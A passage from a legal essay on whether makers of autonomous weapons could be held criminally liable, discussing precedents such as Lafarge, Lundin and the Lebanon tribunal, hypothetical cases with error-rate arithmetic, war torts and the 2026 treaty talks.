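The court could try the maker but not a serving president who ordered the attack, because Article 46A *bis* protects heads of state and senior officials while they are in office. Ayuko criticises this "impunity clause" for shielding the people most likely to direct such crimes. Convicting the maker while the president remained immune would look selective.

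### Companies in other courts

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the United Nations set up to try the killers of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri, was the first international court to try companies for a crime. They were charged with contempt of court for publishing information about confidential witnesses. In 2014 the tribunal's appeals judges relied on Lebanese law and a trend in national laws to hold that "person" in its rules included companies. The tribunal tried two companies, the broadcaster Al Jadeed and the newspaper publisher Akhbar Beirut, although Van Sliedregt writes that it held three television stations in contempt. It acquitted the broadcaster and in 2016 fined the publisher €6,000, less than a third of the editor's fine. These cases show that an international court can try a company, but they are weak evidence that one could do so for war crimes, because every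 court needs some power to protect its witnesses.

National prosecutors have gone further in the case of the French cement company Lafarge, which kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war and paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to do so. In January 2024 France's highest criminal court upheld a charge against the company itself of complicity in crimes against humanity, and the investigation was still open two years later, according to TRIAL International's *The Liability of Legal Persons in the Future Convention* (2026). A separate French case over terrorism financing went to trial in November 2025. In the United States, Lafarge pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and agreed to pay about $778 million in fines and forfeiture.

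In an earlier Lafarge ruling, in 2021, the French court held that knowingly paying millions of dollars to a purely criminal organisation is enough for complicity, even if the company only wants to carry on its business. Under French law, this removes the defence that arms companies would rely on at the ICC, that they only wanted to do business. The ruling is less useful against a maker that sells to a national army, because an army also has lawful purposes.

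In 2021, Swedish prosecutors charged two former executives of Lundin Oil with complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan, and the trial opened in Stockholm in September 2023. The prosecutors also asked the court to fine the company and confiscate its profits from Sudan. Swedish law is closer to the derivative model here, because it treats such a fine as a consequence of an individual's crime, not as a conviction of the company.

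Victims have also won civil cases against companies. In 2024 an American jury ordered the banana company Chiquita to pay $38 million over the deaths of eight Colombians, because the company had financed the paramilitary group responsible. In 2025 another American jury awarded more than $20 million to Sudanese refugees who sued the French bank BNP Paribas. Van Sliedregt suggests, partly because of such results, that international lawyers stop insisting on criminal liability in every case.

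### Two treaties on national law

The Ljubljana–The Hague Convention of 2023 helps countries cooperate in prosecuting genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and other international crimes. Article 15 requires each member to make legal persons liable for participating in the crimes to which it applies the Convention. The liability may be "criminal, civil or administrative", but the penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Each member can therefore choose the kind of liability, and Germany could keep its administrative fines.

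Governments are also preparing a treaty on crimes against humanity, based on a 2019 draft by the International Law Commission. Draft Article 6(8) would require states to establish the liability of legal persons, but only "where appropriate" and subject to national law. TRIAL International, an organisation that campaigns for the prosecution of international crimes, argues that a state could comply with this while doing nothing. The Commission's commentary supports this argument, since it allows a state to decide that corporate liability is inappropriate for crimes against humanity even if the state recognises it for other offences. TRIAL International wants to delete both qualifications and make clear that a company's liability doesn't depend on an individual's.

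France, which had led the campaign for corporate liability in Rome, took a more modest position in the 2026 talks. It supported the principle of liability for legal persons in a single sentence and spent far more time on immunities and the conduct of investigations. It had earlier suggested a separate article modelled on the Ljubljana–The Hague Convention.

The preparatory committee met in January 2026 and will meet again in April 2027, and the conference is to meet for three weeks in 2028 and again in 2029 (United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*). Even a strong text would have a limited effect on makers of autonomous weapons, because a crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a single strike on a market would not normally qualify.

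### Have the objections of 1998 weakened?

Scheffer argued in 2016 that complementarity had become more workable because many more countries could prosecute companies. Van Sliedregt agrees and adds that companies are better able to compensate victims, and that new dangers, including automated weapons, call for a wider approach.

They are right about national law. Biggs finds that most national legal systems now have some way of prosecuting companies for international crimes, and by 2013 Germany, Greece and Latvia were the only European countries with no form of corporate criminal liability. Some governments have also changed their position. Delegates from Mexico and Thailand criticised the French proposal in 1998, but TRIAL International lists both states as supporting a provision in the new treaty. However, that provision would require states to change national law in whatever way suits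 them, which is much easier to accept than an international court that can convict their companies.

The practical objections have weakened less. Article 46C now defines a company's guilt, which critics had complained nobody had done, but it raises new questions about whose acts count. The Lebanon tribunal tried two companies, so Sweden's question about who would represent them can evidently be answered.

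The fear that corporate liability would discourage ratification is harder to test. Only one state has ratified the Malabo Protocol in twelve years, but the Protocol has so many other problems that Article 46C may have little to do with the delay. Van Sliedregt blames the workload that ten additional crimes would create, and Ayuko suspects that leaders dislike any standing criminal court, even one that gives them immunity. There is also little reason to think that countries with large arms industries have become more willing to accept corporate liability. Van Sliedregt suggests that the ICC, under pressure from powerful states, might do better to pursue companies than senior officials. But the largest companies are often based in those same states, which would probably defend them too.

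For the ICC, van Sliedregt would model the rule on European Union fraud law rather than Article 46C. A company would be liable if a person in a leading position committed the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person allowed a subordinate to commit it. The individual would not have to be convicted first, which makes this rule easier for prosecutors to use than the 1998 text. Van Sliedregt prefers it for political reasons, since all EU members accepted it as a compromise, and basing a company's liability on an individual's offence is less controversial than saying a company can have a guilty mind of its own.

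This is probably the most realistic proposed amendment, but the maker in Case A would not be liable under it, because no director knew enough to be guilty and no subordinate committed a crime that better supervision could have prevented. In the variation with the memo, the prosecutor would still have to prove the director's own offence, which requires purpose under Article 25(3)(c).

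## Should makers of autonomous weapons be criminally liable?

At the International Criminal Court, nobody would be guilty of the deaths on the bus in Case B, although the maker's own tests had predicted that kind of mistake. Killings like these are the usual starting point for the argument that makers should face criminal charges. The argument depends on four claims:

- Some unlawful killings by autonomous weapons leave no guilty individual.
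- The maker's decisions in design, testing and sale contribute enough to the harm to justify blaming the maker.
- A company can have the mental element that a crime requires.
- A criminal conviction would add something that damages, payments by states or a ban would not.

### Killings without a guilty individual

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines that a marine weapon, designed to patrol a set region and attack whatever it identifies as an enemy warship, sinks a cruise ship. A war crime requires somebody to act wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that if the people who built and launched the weapon did not act wilfully, nobody has committed a war crime, regardless of how many passengers die. Reading the software afterwards may not identify a culprit either, because large teams write millions of lines of code and no member knows the whole program.

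Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, holds that commanders remain responsible because they decide to deploy the weapon and must take precautions before they do. This is plainly right for some launches. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. A commander who sent such a swarm into an inhabited village could hardly argue that the software had chosen the victims.

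Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks Schmitt's view fails when a drone flies behind enemy lines with its signals jammed, because nobody can check what it detected, even after the strike. That is mainly a problem of evidence. Case B is harder for Schmitt because a commander can take every reasonable precaution and still kill civilians through a defect that only the maker knew about. That commander has complied with the law of war and has no guilty mind.

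The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepts that such gaps exist but doesn't think they count against autonomous weapons in particular. A soldier who fires at a vehicle he honestly mistakes for an enemy tank isn't a war criminal, and neither is one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. For Heller, the gap matters only if it is larger with autonomous weapons than with human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

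Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody can properly compare the errors of humans and autonomous weapons systems (AWS), because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. People and machines also cause errors together, for example when engineers choose poor training data and an operator then trusts the output. Bo also does not accept that the existing accountability gap is inevitable. Calling an error a "mistake" can hide failures across a whole organisation, where the analyst blames the commander's demands, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone feels innocent.

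The lack of statistics weakens both sides' arguments, since nobody can show that autonomous weapons widen the gap. But Heller's missile example helps the case against makers, because the soldier is innocent only as long as he "did not suspect that it might malfunction". In Case B the commander suspected nothing, but the maker had measured the error, so what happened to the bus is quite different from an ordinary accident of war. It might not even be a gap in Crootof's sense, because selling the weapon without disclosing the error looks reckless. It is a gap at the ICC, where recklessness is normally not enough to convict.

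### The maker's share of the blame

A rifle works on the battlefield much as it did in the factory, so the person who fires it bears most of the responsibility. Stamp, in *Assessments of Liability for Violations of International Law*, argues that autonomous weapons are different because the maker's programming decisions and choice of data influence what the weapon later does. This argument doesn't apply to a supplier like Nvidia, which made no such choices.

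Scharf and Bazzy go further in their work on decision-support software. They would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate" and its developers as something like commanders, alongside the officers who use it. Developers could then be liable for errors they should have known about. The analogy is weak once the maker has delivered the weapon, because command responsibility depends on effective control, and a developer who can't recall the weapon or switch it off has none. The analogy is stronger for a maker that keeps updating the software during the war.

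The obvious objection is that states specify these weapons, buy them and choose where to use them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to review the legality of new weapons. Some armed forces also accept error rates much higher than 2 in 100. According to press reports that Scharf and Bazzy cite, the Israeli military widely used Lavender, a system that recommends people as targets, after it reached about 90 per cent accuracy. The maker in Case B could argue that its customer would have bought the weapon anyway.

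That may be true, but disclosure could still have saved the bus. A commander who knew about the error could have kept the weapon away from bus routes or used it only at night. The case for blaming the maker is strongest when the maker hides a known defect. If the maker discloses the defect and the state uses the weapon anyway, most of the blame moves to the state.

Bo uses a comparison with aviation to suggest that courts might otherwise blame the wrong people. Investigators and courts kept focusing on the pilot when something went wrong, even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Some cases about self-driving cars have followed the same pattern. An operator who had thirty seconds to supervise a weapon is easier to prosecute than a company whose engineers made hundreds of small decisions over five years.

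Liability for known defects gives makers a reason not to look for them. For example, a maker that never tests how its weapon responds to buses has no error rate for buses to conceal. Scharf and Bazzy recognise this incentive and think that liability as an accessory (a helper in the crime) would remove it. But their proposal partly depends on "knowing contributions", which would leave the incentive in place. A test of what the maker *should* have known works better, and the Malabo Protocol already has one for companies.

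### Whether a company can have a guilty mind

A company can act on decisions that no single employee made, which is the organisational model's answer to Greece's objection in 1998 that all guilt is individual. Stamp suggests that, for evidence, a court would need a record of what people in the company did and decided, and why, at each stage of the system's development, because technical specifications alone wouldn't explain these choices.

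This answer has some force in Case A but helps the prosecution little in Case B, because the board presumably knew the test results, so there is no divided knowledge to combine. The company still cannot be complicit, because the commander committed no crime. Either the company must be the principal offender, the one that commits the crime, or the law must accept a weaker mental element.

Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", which includes using someone as an unwitting tool. If the International Criminal Court could try companies, a prosecutor might compare the maker to somebody who gives a courier a parcel with a bomb inside. But the sender wants the bomb to go off, while the maker would prefer that its weapon never hit civilians, so the prosecutor would have to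 show that knowing it would happen is enough for liability.

### The arithmetic of Case B

Suppose that the buyer's weapons encounter 500 buses during a campaign, and that each encounter has an independent 2 per cent chance of a mistaken attack. The expected number of mistaken attacks is 500 × 0.02 = 10. The chance of no mistaken attacks is 0.98 to the power of 500, or about 1 in 24,000. When the board approved the sale, it could therefore be about 99.996 per cent sure that the weapons would mistakenly attack at least one bus. The probability of at least one mistaken attack passes one half after 35 encounters.

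The board was nearly certain, as Article 30 requires, that the campaign as a whole would cause deaths, but the probability of deaths in the particular attack that killed people was 2 per cent.

There is a case for looking at the whole campaign, because the board's single decision to sell covered all 500 encounters. If a man scattered 500 explosive devices on the road to a school, each with a 2 per cent chance of going off, few people would accept that he didn't know a child would be hurt. But the managers of a large tunnelling project or a car company may be equally sure that their work will eventually kill somebody, and courts don't treat those deaths as intentional. The probabilities are the same in all these examples, but the examples differ in whether the person had a good reason to take the risk and was honest about it. That is a question about recklessness rather than intent.

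A criminal charge must also concern a particular attack, and the most relevant war crime is defined by what the attacker aims at. Bo cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that such crimes require direct intent. On that reading, even certainty that a bus would be hit might not be enough, because the maker would not have aimed at civilians. The separate crime of causing clearly excessive civilian harm requires knowledge about a specific attack, which the board also lacked.

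The arithmetic is also less reliable than it looks. The software might fail only on one model of bus, and a city may have hundreds of those buses or none. The average could still be ten errors per campaign, but most campaigns would have none and a few would have a great many, so the board could no longer be sure how many to expect in any one campaign. Bo adds that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of test data and may not hold in new circumstances. Defence lawyers would presumably make both points.

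On the other hand, saying that the weapon mistakes 2 in 100 buses for military vehicles makes it sound safer than it is. If the weapons meet 500 buses and 50 military vehicles, and recognise every military vehicle, they attack 60 vehicles, of which 10, or one in six, are buses. Bo notes that there is no agreement on what error rate would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. This example suggests that any such limit should depend on where the weapon is used as well as how it performs in tests.

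### Changing the mental element

Bo expects the law to move from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, with judges asking what the user of a weapon could foresee. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who supply a system despite a known, substantial risk of unlawful harm have a state of mind close to *dolus eventualis*, which roughly means foreseeing a crime as a real possibility and going ahead anyway. In support, they cite Germain Katanga's conviction for contributing to a group's crimes. They would fill the role of the missing principal perpetrator by treating the AI as an unindicted "digital co-perpetrator".

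This doesn't really solve Case B. Katanga knew that a group of people intended to commit crimes, but there is no such group in Case B. The machine can't take the group's place, because Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that AI can't form intent.

Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake would go further and adopt strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind. They rely on the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which holds participants in a common criminal plan liable for foreseeable crimes outside it. Scharf and Bazzy rightly object that this doctrine still requires foreseeability. The Rome Statute doesn't include the doctrine, and the United Nations-backed court in Cambodia refused to apply it.

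If states amended the Rome Statute to make recklessness sufficient, the directors in Case B could be guilty as individuals, because they knew about the error and sold the weapon anyway. Prosecutors would not need corporate liability to have someone to charge. If states instead extended the Statute to companies but kept the present mental element, neither the company nor its directors could be convicted.

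The usual argument, that companies should be prosecuted because there is an accountability gap, has a serious weakness. In Case A, combining the employees' knowledge might help to convict the company, but there is no accountability gap because the commander is guilty. In Case B there is a gap, but the company lacks the necessary intent. The argument works best in a variation of Case B where the testers file their results, the sales department never reads them, and the board approves the sale without asking about them. Perhaps no individual knew enough to be reckless, but the company as a whole did. Even then, the prosecutor would need both a mental element lower than intent and the organisational model.

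A separate offence of selling a weapon while concealing a known error rate would be simpler. The crime would be complete at the sale, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent for a particular attack or find a guilty commander. It would be a crime of dishonesty and dangerous trading, not a war crime, and national legislatures could create it without amending the Rome Statute. They would also need to require makers to test their weapons, because makers would otherwise avoid learning the error rate.

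### What a conviction would add

Writers who want the law to cover companies often don't say whether the liability should be criminal. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls for "liability for the companies that build them" without specifying the kind. Stamp says there is a compelling need to examine why the Rome Statute has no provision on companies, which is more cautious than calling for an amendment.

Crootof thinks criminal law suits outrages such as massacres and slavery, which states want to prohibit absolutely, but is the wrong tool for accidents. Crootof considers autonomous weapons too useful to prohibit and thinks they might even prove more humane than soldiers. Industrial machinery once posed a similar problem by accidentally injuring large numbers of strangers, and courts responded by developing tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs. Crootof proposes "war torts", serious violations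 of the laws of war for which the state that used the weapon would have to pay.

For the families of the people on the bus, a war tort claim would be much better than a failed prosecution. They could receive money from the state, which can afford to pay, without proving that anyone had a guilty mind. But the maker would keep its profit unless the state recovered the money or switched to another supplier, and a government at war may be reluctant to quarrel with an important supplier. The state's payment also wouldn't establish that the company did anything wrong. War torts would face political obstacles too. Crootof notes that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, and few have come into force.

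Suing the maker directly would deal with the problem of its profits. American law protects military contractors from many such claims, but in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court made one form of protection available only if the contractor had warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of. The maker in Case B gave no warning, so it would lose that defence, although American courts have other grounds for dismissing claims about combat. If victims can win such a case, a conviction mainly adds public condemnation, along with penalties such as a criminal fine. Otherwise, prosecution may be the only way to hold the company accountable.

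### Campaign groups and the treaty talks

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that programmers and manufacturers, as well as commanders and operators, would probably escape liability under existing law, and that victims would struggle to sue. It concluded from this that states should ban fully autonomous weapons, not that prosecutors should get new powers over companies. The two groups' 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, again treats the lack of accountability as a reason for a treaty.

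Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told delegates at the United Nations that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). In a second statement, it called for turning the delegates' text into a legally binding instrument (*Box IV*, 2026). These positions are compatible with prosecuting makers but don't require it.

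A treaty can also combine a ban with criminal liability. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires its members to impose criminal penalties on people who break the ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make it a crime to produce or sell a prohibited type, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the maker intended to kill civilians.

The expert text that governments discussed in 2026 contained some of the necessary standards. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required testing in realistic and variable conditions, and required weapons to identify and select targets predictably and reliably. These rules address the defect in Case B much better than another restriction the ICRC wants, which would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are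 military by nature, such as tanks. That restriction would protect a civilian bus that had carried soldiers earlier in the day, but not a bus that the software mistakes for a tank.

The draft's requirements could still affect makers indirectly, because states would have to write them into contracts and national law. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticizes the final expert report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. Scharf and Bazzy doubt that a new treaty is wise, because many governments resist binding limits and reopening the subject could weaken the existing Geneva Conventions.

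Countries failed to start negotiating a treaty at the Geneva review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The 128 member countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled. They will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).
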